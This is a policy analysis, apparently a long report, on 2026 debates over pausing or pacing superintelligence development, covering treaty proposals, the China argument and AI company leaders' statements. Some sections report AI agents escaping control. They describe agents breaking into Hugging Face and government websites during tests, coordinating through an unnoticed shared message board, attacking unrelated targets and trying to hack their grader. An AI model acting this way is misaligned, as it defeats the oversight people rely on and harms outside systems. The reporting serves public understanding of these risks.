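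Hardin also lists people who spent their careers on military and nuclear threats, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official. Wolfsthal argued that nobody should release AI as lethal as humanity until its developers know it cannot escape human control. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who also signed, had told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races with China, one a familiar contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and the other an unprecedented race toward superintelligence (Beall, 2025).

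That distinction lets China hawks oppose superintelligence without softening their position on China. It is harder to apply to a company's next model, which may be both a better commercial product and a step toward superintelligence.

Some of the clergy object on moral grounds. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral, unnecessary and dangerous. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals was less absolute and warned against building them "without clear and morally informed parameters". Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, worried about human rights and dignity. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about chatbots that groom children and make money from advertising, and said this is what technology companies mean by superintelligence. His concern is very different from Bengio's, and a ban on superintelligence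 would leave most of those products on sale.

The populist right's case is mainly about power. Steve Bannon, a strategist in Donald Trump's first White House and now a podcaster, signed the statement, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Bannon later told Axios that "the Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers of rapid development without guardrails and had put the nation and mankind in jeopardy (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). In this view, a few rich men are making a decision that belongs to American citizens. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, uses almost the same language. When he called for a ban in September 2026, he said humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Distrust of the companies seems to unite left and right more than any shared estimate of extinction risk.

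Many signers also want to keep the useful part of AI. Moore, Gordon-Levitt, the author Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry all contrasted superintelligence with controllable tools for uses such as medicine. Two years earlier, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had set out a theory of the difference in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), based on three properties: high capability, generality and autonomy. The systems of the time lacked at least one of these at human level. They might be very capable but narrow, or general but in need of constant human oversight. A system that combined all three at the level of the best humans could replace people wholesale.

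This partly defines a "tool", but the boundary between tools and autonomous systems has moved since then. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that companies were by then disclosing that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. A lawmaker who wanted to protect tools and forbid autonomous general systems would now have to decide what to do about products already on the market.

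### What the advocacy groups would put into law

Several groups have more specific policies than the statement does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, published a draft treaty in November 2025, which its *Summary* (2026) describes. ControlAI lobbies lawmakers for a worldwide ban. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that organises protests, has a written proposal (PauseAI, 2024). Other reformers would require safety tests and let development continue, which is close to how Russell reads the statement.

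| Advocates | What they would stop | How they deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence, until both conditions hold | Left open in the statement |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence everywhere | An international agreement with verification |
| MIRI | Large training runs and some AI research | A treaty between the two countries, reached in stages |
| PauseAI | Training models stronger than GPT-4, until they are safe and under democratic control | A treaty for all UN members |
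| Supporters of testing without a pause | The release of models that fail | Chinese and American development both continue |

MIRI's version would be the most drastic. A training run that used more than 10²² arithmetic operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and one that used more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, which is more than ten times that limit.

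The draft would also force owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a well-funded university lab could afford. The limit is this low because even a small hidden cluster could eventually train a capable model. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% of that is a reasonable average during training. At that rate, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. With a training method ten times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in six months. MIRI would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

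Together, these rules are a serious answer to the claim that nobody can verify an agreement. Most AI chips depend on designs from Nvidia, factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC and machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so inspectors would know where to look. MIRI's Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling harmless from dangerous computing is harder. It would also be very hard to win support for the terms in Washington. Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centers, China could veto decisions of the governing council, and either side could withdraw with a year's notice. As a last resort, members could attack facilities developing superintelligence, including with military force.

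MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign this at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking chips within their own borders. Next, they would open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later test inspection methods and negotiate limits. A government could take the early steps without deciding to pause, while building the means to pause later.

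ControlAI has concentrated on persuading legislators, and since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff under a US director, Connor Leahy, who signed the 2023 letter. In Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the group rejects both policies in the title. It argues that a ban on new American data centers doesn't directly address the danger and would still leave room to build dangerous AI. The *Campaign Statement* for its Canadian campaign borrows Ronald Reagan's phrase about Soviet arms control, "trust but verify". *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the group's longer treaty plan, argues that the plan would probably struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works.

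PauseAI's position on a unilateral pause is less clear than its defenders suggest. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined debate on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter protests that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and cites PauseAI's *FAQ*, which says the group is primarily asking for a treaty that China also signs. But in its 2024 proposal, PauseAI wrote that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" stop training right now. It conceded that no country could be expected to risk its competitive position for long if others kept going. The group mainly demands a mutual pause, but it has also called for the unilateral pause that opponents attribute to it.

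Testing without a pause avoids most of this trouble. A company could keep training its next model while examiners tested the last one, so testing before release need not reduce the United States' lead. The bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were discussing in September takes this approach. Its weakness is that a model can do damage before release, as the break-ins during testing showed.

### Would a winner control what it built?

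The advocates' main reply to the China argument is that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control. MIRI makes the strongest version of this argument, saying that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with present methods. The advocates accept that China might keep going and might even overtake the United States, but they dispute that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger a pause averts.

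The case against superintelligence is a better argument for a treaty than for the United States stopping alone, because an American pause would not keep China from building it. Most of the groups that favor a pause want a mutual one for this reason.

Critics reply that the argument rests on an unproven assumption that loss of control is likely. If the builders keep control, the lead is valuable again, and Dario Amodei's fear of a Chinese government with obedient superintelligent weapons applies again. Experts disagree about the risk. PauseAI cites older surveys in which AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome anywhere from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean was about 14% and the median 5%. PauseAI admits that selection could bias both groups' estimates, since people who fear AI go into safety work and people who expect good from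 it build it.

In the game described earlier, a country gains 10 points by racing alone and loses 100 if there is a disaster. If the chance of disaster with one racer is 5%, racing alone brings an expected gain of 5 points, so each side is tempted to cheat on a pause. At 14%, it brings an expected loss of 4 points, so neither side has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to comply. Someone with the median view (5%) and someone with the mean view (14%) could therefore disagree about whether a treaty would hold, even if they agreed about everything concerning China. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows how much the result depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure.

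A more radical objection is that even misaligned AI might leave people alone. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often cooperate with or avoid each other, and that AI would probably do the same with humans. That may be right while both sides can hurt each other, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, which would outperform everyone at nearly everything and so might have little to fear from us.

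PauseAI compares advanced AI to a plane whose engineers give it a 14% chance of crashing, and asks whether anyone would board. The comparison is persuasive if staying on the ground is safe, but supporters of the China argument think China would build the technology anyway and put everyone at risk. PauseAI replies that China already has stricter AI rules than almost any other country, that a controlling government has more reason to fear uncontrollable technology, and that China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. These points make Chinese interest in a deal plausible, but they are weak evidence that China would stop, since rules on what chatbots may say have not kept Chinese companies from building stronger models.

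### The Pro-Human Assembly

The coalition met in person at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute hosted in Washington on 15 September 2026. The institute had spent the year widening its appeal. In February it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal safety rules. In March it announced a project on harm from AI companions with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". The declaration covered human agency, concentrated power and corporate accountability, a much broader platform than a ban on superintelligence.

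*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people came. The two main speakers were Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Bannon. Curi reported that the line-up announced the day before also included Senator Marsha Blackburn and two Democrats, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Alex Bores of the New York Assembly. Blackburn was the only Republican officeholder listed. Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic over safety, was due to appear alongside union leaders, San Francisco's Catholic archbishop and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot.

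Sanders told the audience that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He called on Trump to use his summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon instead demanded that the United States "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). The quarantine would cut off China's access to chips, including smuggled ones, and stop the theft of American technology.

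Sanders and Bannon disputed different parts of the China argument. Sanders assumes that China might stop if Trump made an offer, while Bannon assumes it won't and wants to make sure it cannot overtake a slower America. If losing American chips slowed Chinese developers, the United States could pause for longer without falling behind, which is a point in favor of Bannon's plan. But a complete cut-off could also push Beijing to spend more on its own chips, or make it less willing to bargain. Sanders and Bannon could perhaps combine their plans by offering China access to chips in return for limits on training, though Bannon showed no interest in such a trade.

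### From a shared demand to a bill

They also differed on the means. Bannon said Congress would take too long and that slowing AI down would require "executive action". Sanders was preparing a bill with Casar, a fellow progressive, which they unveiled a week later, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An executive order would leave the decision to Trump, and Sanders had just said on the same stage that Trump's "ignorance" on AI was embarrassing.

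The 2025 statement would need rewriting before it could serve as a law. Its signers asked for a prohibition that scientists and the public could later lift. Sanders wants a permanent ban, and Axios quotes him defining superintelligence as a mind that is smarter than any human and can operate "independently beyond our control". Read literally, that definition would exempt a superintelligence that stayed under human control, although Moore's moral objection and the unions' fears about jobs would apply equally to such a system.

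Members of the coalition also care more about other causes. Garcia told Axios that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill, saying "we don't trade lives". Congress has mostly been negotiating such trades, pairing federal safety rules with a block on state laws. Blackburn has herself been drafting a federal law that would override state ones, so she could easily end up on the opposite side from others who fought the 2025 proposal to ban state AI laws.

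The alliance is weakest in Congress, where a bill needs Republican votes. Bannon has an audience but is not a member. On the day of the Assembly, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. A day later, Elizabeth Warren, a liberal Democrat, became the next senator to back a pause. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. The pattern was less partisan outside Congress. Florida, a Republican-run state, asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which would in effect be a conditional freeze on one company.

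### Bengio's appeal to the companies' staff

In an open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged researchers at the leading labs to quit if they put safety first. He wrote that he did not expect sufficient government regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it. He also wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship.

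In the letter, Bengio admits that he dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he loved the work and could not face the possibility that it might do harm. He thinks some lab employees now reason the same way. He quotes Coxon, who says people at Anthropic were resigned to the race happening regardless and tried to do their own part safely.

Bengio rejects the China argument, along with each American company's belief that it must beat the others because only it can be trusted. He says neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build such AI safely. This is also the advocates' main reply, but Bengio uses it to justify a unilateral step. Resignations in San Francisco would not slow a lab in Hangzhou, and they might not slow the American labs much either if the people who left were the ones asking for caution. Bengio concedes that staff have information and resources that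 outsiders lack.

Bengio wrote that LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, needed people. It had just secured more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. He therefore has an interest in the resignations, but his appeal is also more practical than a call to walk out and protest, because he has somewhere for those who resign to go. Five days later, Bengio and Hinton were among some 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator and asked companies to make AI security breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

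## The AI company leaders who asked for a slowdown in 2026

Before Bengio urged lab employees to resign, the heads of three large American AI companies had publicly agreed that the industry was moving too fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX now also builds AI models, supported him the same day, but none of the three offered to stop AI development.

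Amodei explained his position at much greater length than the others, in four essays and a December post. Over the year he went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to proposing legislation for one, but his view of what a Chinese lead would mean did not change.

### From "untenable" to aircraft-style testing

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, whether by agreement or by law, he expected authoritarian countries to keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because AI has so much economic and military value and there is no way to enforce a deal.

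He thought the companies' race was the easier problem, since industry standards and regulation could manage it within democracies. He thought only a "slight moderation" of the race between states was possible. Democracies could delay China by a few years by denying it chips and the machines that make them. They could then use that time to build AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead.

Amodei's case for the embargo weakens his claim that nobody could enforce a pause. If advanced chips are scarce and traceable enough to keep out of China, inspectors can also count them. The main difference is that the United States can refuse to sell chips on its own, but it needs Beijing's permission to inspect Chinese data centers.

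Amodei had decided by June, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that disclosure rules were no longer enough. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models endangered computer security, and he expected biological risks to follow. He proposed regulating such models like aircraft, with a qualified outside body testing each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He said tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material, but did not want policy to get ahead of the dangers.

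A footnote in the June essay cites *When AI Builds Itself*, in which Anthropic's in-house institute released internal data on the possibility of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. That possibility makes the China argument stronger and more frightening. Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The measured American lead is far shorter than three years. A lead of months could grow into one of years if the leader's AI did the research, and China could gain that lead if American companies stopped at the wrong moment.

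Amodei said in this period that China could not be trusted, and his June proposals left little for Beijing to negotiate. He wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and withhold them from everyone else. Other countries could join later if they met its standards, and ideally the coalition would grow to include the whole world. He did not yet have a plan for asking China to slow down.

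### The July statement and the Hugging Face incident

On 28 July, researchers and policy analysts published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signers at launch, including staff of the leading labs. The signers asked only for the means to slow frontier development later if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August post on the blog thezvi, stresses that the signers were not asking anyone to pause.

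One supporter, Daniel Eth, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. Eth said pacing means not disabling the brakes and not adding a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

Others signed out of much greater fear. Drake Thomas, an employee of Anthropic, which builds the technology, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, and the chance of a future that falls radically short of what was possible at another 30%, though Thomas called these figures very approximate. People who disagreed widely about the danger could apparently sign the same mildly worded statement.

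The policy analyst Samuel Hammond made a detailed case for preparing now. He thought several American companies were close to automating the whole cycle of AI research. Improvements that had recently taken three to six months might then arrive at least every 24 hours. He saw the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, chiefly with each other and to a lesser extent with China. He suggested an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under government supervision. The companies could use it to share safety practices, pay for outside checks and coordinate delays. Hammond proposed dealing with China after the Americans had solved the problem at home.

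That order makes sense because the statement asks only for the ability to slow AI development. Building that ability does not shrink the US lead, though using it would. Opponents worried instead about who would control it. A body that can slow every leading lab has great power over the economy, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, concedes on his blog that this power is a reasonable concern.

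By then the public had learned that OpenAI had lost control of some of its own agents. During a test of their hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI investigated and found that for months its models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board during training. Nobody at the company had noticed until after the hack. Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their own systems and reported that some of their models had also escaped control.

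Amodei later described the agents as a swarm that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The economic damage was small, but the episode mattered because it combined several failures that safety researchers had mostly discussed as hypotheticals, and because the company responsible had missed the warning signs for so long.

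The incident led some people to favor stopping without waiting for anyone else. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the labs were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the situation was so dangerous that each had reason to stop, and a lab that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. In the game described earlier, this is the case where an extra racer adds so much danger that dropping out is the better choice even if the rival continues. Irving acknowledged that his conclusion depends on how dangerous things are. The blogger thezvi did not think the danger had reached that point, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

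### Amodei's September proposal

Public alarm grew again in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Amodei published an essay days later. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the essay was not necessarily a reply to Coxon but would have much the same effect.

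In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that he feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with more capable agents. He warned that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He showed no calculation for this, though few people are better placed to guess what the next models will be able to do.

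Amodei still thought the 2023 pause letter had been a mistake, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Matheny and Sankar had raised the same objection in the Senate hearing that spring, when they asked what anyone would do with the time. Amodei now answered that current models cheat, deceive and hack in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

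His plan had three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, roughly like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

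Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would work inside the company, as bank supervisors sometimes do at banks, and would examine the training process as well as finished models. Without them, outsiders would find it nearly impossible to check a promise to slow down. The evaluators would do domestically some of the work that inspectors would do under MIRI's draft treaty.

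The second step needs the government. Competitors who agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law, and Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging". In April, Katja Grace had pointed out in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were all warning of a huge, imminent risk while taking part in the race, and asked why they could not simply talk to each other. An informal agreement among the four would not, however, bind Meta, a new startup or any company in China.

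On China, the essay was much closer to Amodei's January position. Bauschard quotes Amodei agreeing with Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Amodei would have democracies slow down only by as much as their lead. But he now asked governments to attempt some coordination with authoritarian countries, which in January he had seen no way to persuade to stop.

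### The November principles and a speed limit on self-improvement

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details.

Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The government could block a public release, as in the June plan, and now also training and internal use. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The last two principles were a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

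Letting a regulator block training goes well beyond letting the government stop a release, which Cruz and his colleagues considered in the September Senate talks. A regulator that can block training could impose a freeze on one company, and perhaps on all of them if every proposed training run failed the test. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

The speed limit might be a waiting period during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Yang (2026) reported on the Chinese technology site DoNews that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law.

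Such a wait would slow progress only a little at today's pace, but a great deal if AI research became automatic. A leap of the size Hammond described now takes three to six months, so a company makes two to four a year and a 14-day wait hardly matters. If leaps came daily, 365 generations of models could build on each other in a year. A 14-day wait would allow about 26, and a wait of 60 to 90 days only four to six. The effect would depend heavily on how Congress defined a model with "significantly greater capabilities", since a company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements that each fall below the threshold.

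The rule would also pose the hardest problem for anyone worried about China, because it would slow American companies most just when automated research made each month of work most valuable. A Chinese company with no waiting period could then overtake them within weeks, provided it had comparable models and enough chips. The wait would be much safer if Chinese developers were far behind or short of computing power.

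Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Stanton quotes Amodei saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Yang reports that the delay was at least six weeks, that the company was moving more than 100 people from core development to safety, alignment and monitoring, and that it had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

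A six-week delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a close commercial race. It is also a small test of the claim that no company can slow down alone, since Anthropic chose a delay that its competitors did not have to match. But six weeks is well within even the shorter estimates of the American lead, and the other American labs could keep working, so the delay provides little evidence about whether the whole country could slow down for long without losing its lead.

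### The December condition

In the November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits were great, and that he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed that.

Six days later, on 6 December, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes". He thought the chances of this were "very low", especially of keeping a pause in place for long, but that governments should try anyway. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post at length.

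The two positions are hard to reconcile completely. A global, verified pause would remove the objection that China might build AI first, but it would still postpone the benefits that made pausing "undesirable" in November. Perhaps Amodei meant only that the kinds of pause on offer were undesirable. Either way, he now says he would accept the delay if China did too, which he had not said in January.

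| Date in 2026 | What Amodei was willing to support | What he expected from China |
|---|---|---|
| January | Slight moderation, using time gained by denying China chips | It would keep going, and nobody could enforce a deal |
| June | Mandatory tests and power to block releases | It would stay outside a coalition of democracies unless it met the coalition's terms |
| September | A slower pace among democracies, within the size of their lead | Some coordination might be possible, but hard to verify |
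| November | Legal limits on self-improvement and on the industry's pace | It must not get there first, though talks were worthwhile |
| December | A global, verifiable pause as well | It would probably not keep to a pause for long, but might slow down somewhat |

Of the four premises of the China argument, Amodei has held most firmly to the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger a pause averts. He has softened on the claim that a verifiable agreement is impossible, and now considers one improbable but worth pursuing. He has also softened a little on whether China would slow down. In the December post he predicted that the Communist Party would restrain its AI companies somewhat, because it sees AI as an ordinary political threat, as it once saw its technology industry. On his account, Beijing could slow AI development to protect its power even if it did not share American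 fears about superintelligence or trust American promises.

Amodei considers a full pause much less likely than what he calls a "global slowdown", in which democracies would regulate their own companies strictly and restrictions on technology would slow China down. The US and Chinese governments would also negotiate some measures, such as hotlines for reporting AI incidents and a ban on the most horrific military uses. In his November essay, he had already applauded the White House for agreeing to an incident hotline with China. A hotline does not slow research, but it would give the two governments practice in telling each other about failures, which a verified pause would also require. Yang reports that Amodei also supports British prime minister Andy Burnham's attempt to win agreement on global AI safety rules during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

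### Why the slowdown comes with chip controls

Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales long before it wanted a slowdown. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already hold a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

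Once Amodei proposed a slowdown, the chip controls had a second purpose, which was to make room for it. He wants an extra year or two to work on safety, but he also wants the democracies to slow down by no more than their lead. With a lead of three to six and a half months, he can't have both if China keeps working at full speed.

The earlier formula gives the slowdown in China that would remove the contradiction. If American companies worked at half speed for two years, they would make one year of ordinary progress, and safety researchers would get the extra year Amodei wants. If China started three months behind, it could make at most 15 months of ordinary progress in that time without overtaking them, so it would have to work at no more than about 63% of its normal speed. If it started six and a half months behind, the limit would be about 77%. Export controls would therefore have to slow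 China by between about 23% and 37% for two years, which is a large effect but perhaps not an impossible one.

Besides buying chips, a Chinese company could get powerful AI by renting computing power in a data center abroad, stealing a finished model, or using distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In the November essay, Amodei proposed to block all of these. Stanton quotes him saying that combining such barriers with domestic regulation would give the United States "the best of both worlds". On the day of the September essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, likewise asked the government both to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require tests of American models.

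The pairing also has a political advantage. A senator who fears that regulation would help China can support the chip controls to offset that help, and one who fears AI itself can support the regulation. Members of Congress may not accept the bargain, though, because those who take a hard line on China disagree about chip sales and even more about slowing down at home. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed Amodei all year on China and on open-weight models.

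Timing is a weakness of the plan. Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm might be possible within six to twelve months of September 2026, but an embargo mainly limits the clusters China can build later and leaves it the chips it already has. New controls might so protect a slowdown in 2028 better than one in 2027. Stopping theft and distillation could work sooner, because Chinese developers would lose access to each new American model as it appeared.

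The controls may also make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. He wants the United States to ask China for restraint while "holding the line" on exports, so Beijing would be negotiating with a country that openly aims to keep it behind. Amodei doesn't seem to rely much on Chinese goodwill. In his December forecast, he attributes most of China's slowdown to American restrictions and the Communist Party's own fears, and only a little to negotiation. This makes his plan more robust than one that depends on a treaty, but it gives China little reason to sign the verified pause he says he would welcome.

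### Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Meta

Altman wrote briefly on 12 September that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access, according to Berkowitz. Two leading companies had now committed to Amodei's first step, and the White House later recommended similar measures across the industry in an accord on superintelligence.

In 2025 OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any AI that reached a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. In August 2026 it applied that label to a new model, Astra, and slowed its development because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. thezvi credited the company with locking the model down, but noted that Altman was not interested in an extended pause and still meant to release Astra soon. OpenAI has since released it. The company can say that it kept its promise, because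 it had promised to wait only for safeguards, but the episode delayed just one product and did not change the industry's pace.

By early December Altman was predicting that humanity was on the eve of the singularity, the point beyond which no one can foresee AI progress. He also backed limits on AI's capabilities. Meanwhile, OpenAI was telling employees to embrace pressure from Wall Street before a stock market listing planned for 2027. International Business Times carried both stories. Investors who buy shares for growth will dislike a voluntary slowdown, so a legal limit that also binds competitors may be the only kind OpenAI could keep to for long.

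Musk wrote only "Dario is right," without conditions. He had already supported a larger request by signing the 2023 pause letter. Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Musk therefore has some interest in Anthropic's success, although he also competes with it. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators, but Musk's post did not commit SpaceX to do the same.

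Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, were not among the supporters Berkowitz listed that day. In the April post, Grace named Hassabis as one of the four leaders who warn of the danger while helping to create it, but that does not mean he endorsed a slower pace. Meta made its own written promise in 2025 to stop developing a frontier AI if it judged that the system had reached a critical level of risk that nothing could reduce.

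In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to try to hold their companies to these promises. He quoted commitments that OpenAI and Meta made in 2025 and Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. Sanders argued that the moment had come and told them to pause. But under all three promises, the company decides when its own threshold has been crossed, so it can easily agree with the principle and deny that it applies yet.

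Those promises also did not depend on China. On paper, each company had agreed to stop alone if its models became too dangerous to manage. In December, Amodei said Anthropic should not pause unilaterally, which looks like a retreat from that promise. In November, though, he had allowed an exception if Anthropic no longer believed anyone could build AI safely. Berkowitz wrote that the company had gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

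### Regulatory capture and who should set the pace

Some investors and political opponents think Amodei is seeking a slowdown to protect his company. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei had made the case to "stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", as quoted by Berkowitz. The investor Gavin Baker and David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had backed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, have also accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that established firms can handle but competitors cannot.

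The charge is plausible in outline. Outside evaluators, licensed tests and risk reports for each training run cost money, and Anthropic can afford them more easily than a new competitor can. The rules could be especially hard on developers of open-weight models. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded if a test later finds a problem, so a careful regulator might hold such models to a higher standard or block them.

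Amodei answered part of this in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, noting that the California and New York laws Anthropic supported exempt companies below a revenue threshold, so they apply to Anthropic but not to startups. That is a good reply about those two laws, which mostly require disclosure, but it is weaker for his later proposals. The June plan applied to models above a computing-power threshold, which a well-funded startup could cross before it had much revenue.

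In the September essay he wrote that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when this led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He added in November that it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The postponed training run partly supports him. But he also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was ahead in September, and it would keep its lead if every company slowed down equally.

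Whether a slowdown would favor the leader depends on which companies it restricts. If the law restrained only the most advanced companies, Anthropic would lose ground, because those behind could keep working at full speed and catch up, just as China could under a unilateral American pause. Anthropic would gain if the law also held back the followers or kept open-weight models off the market. The critics' case is therefore strongest against the parts of the plan that would affect companies behind the frontier, such as a crackdown on distillation that prevented small American developers from learning from the largest models.

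Altman and Musk's support also complicates the accusation, because two competitors would have little reason to endorse a plan to concentrate power with Anthropic alone. They might still endorse a plan that favored the largest companies together, and none of the three proposed a rule that would shrink the leading companies.

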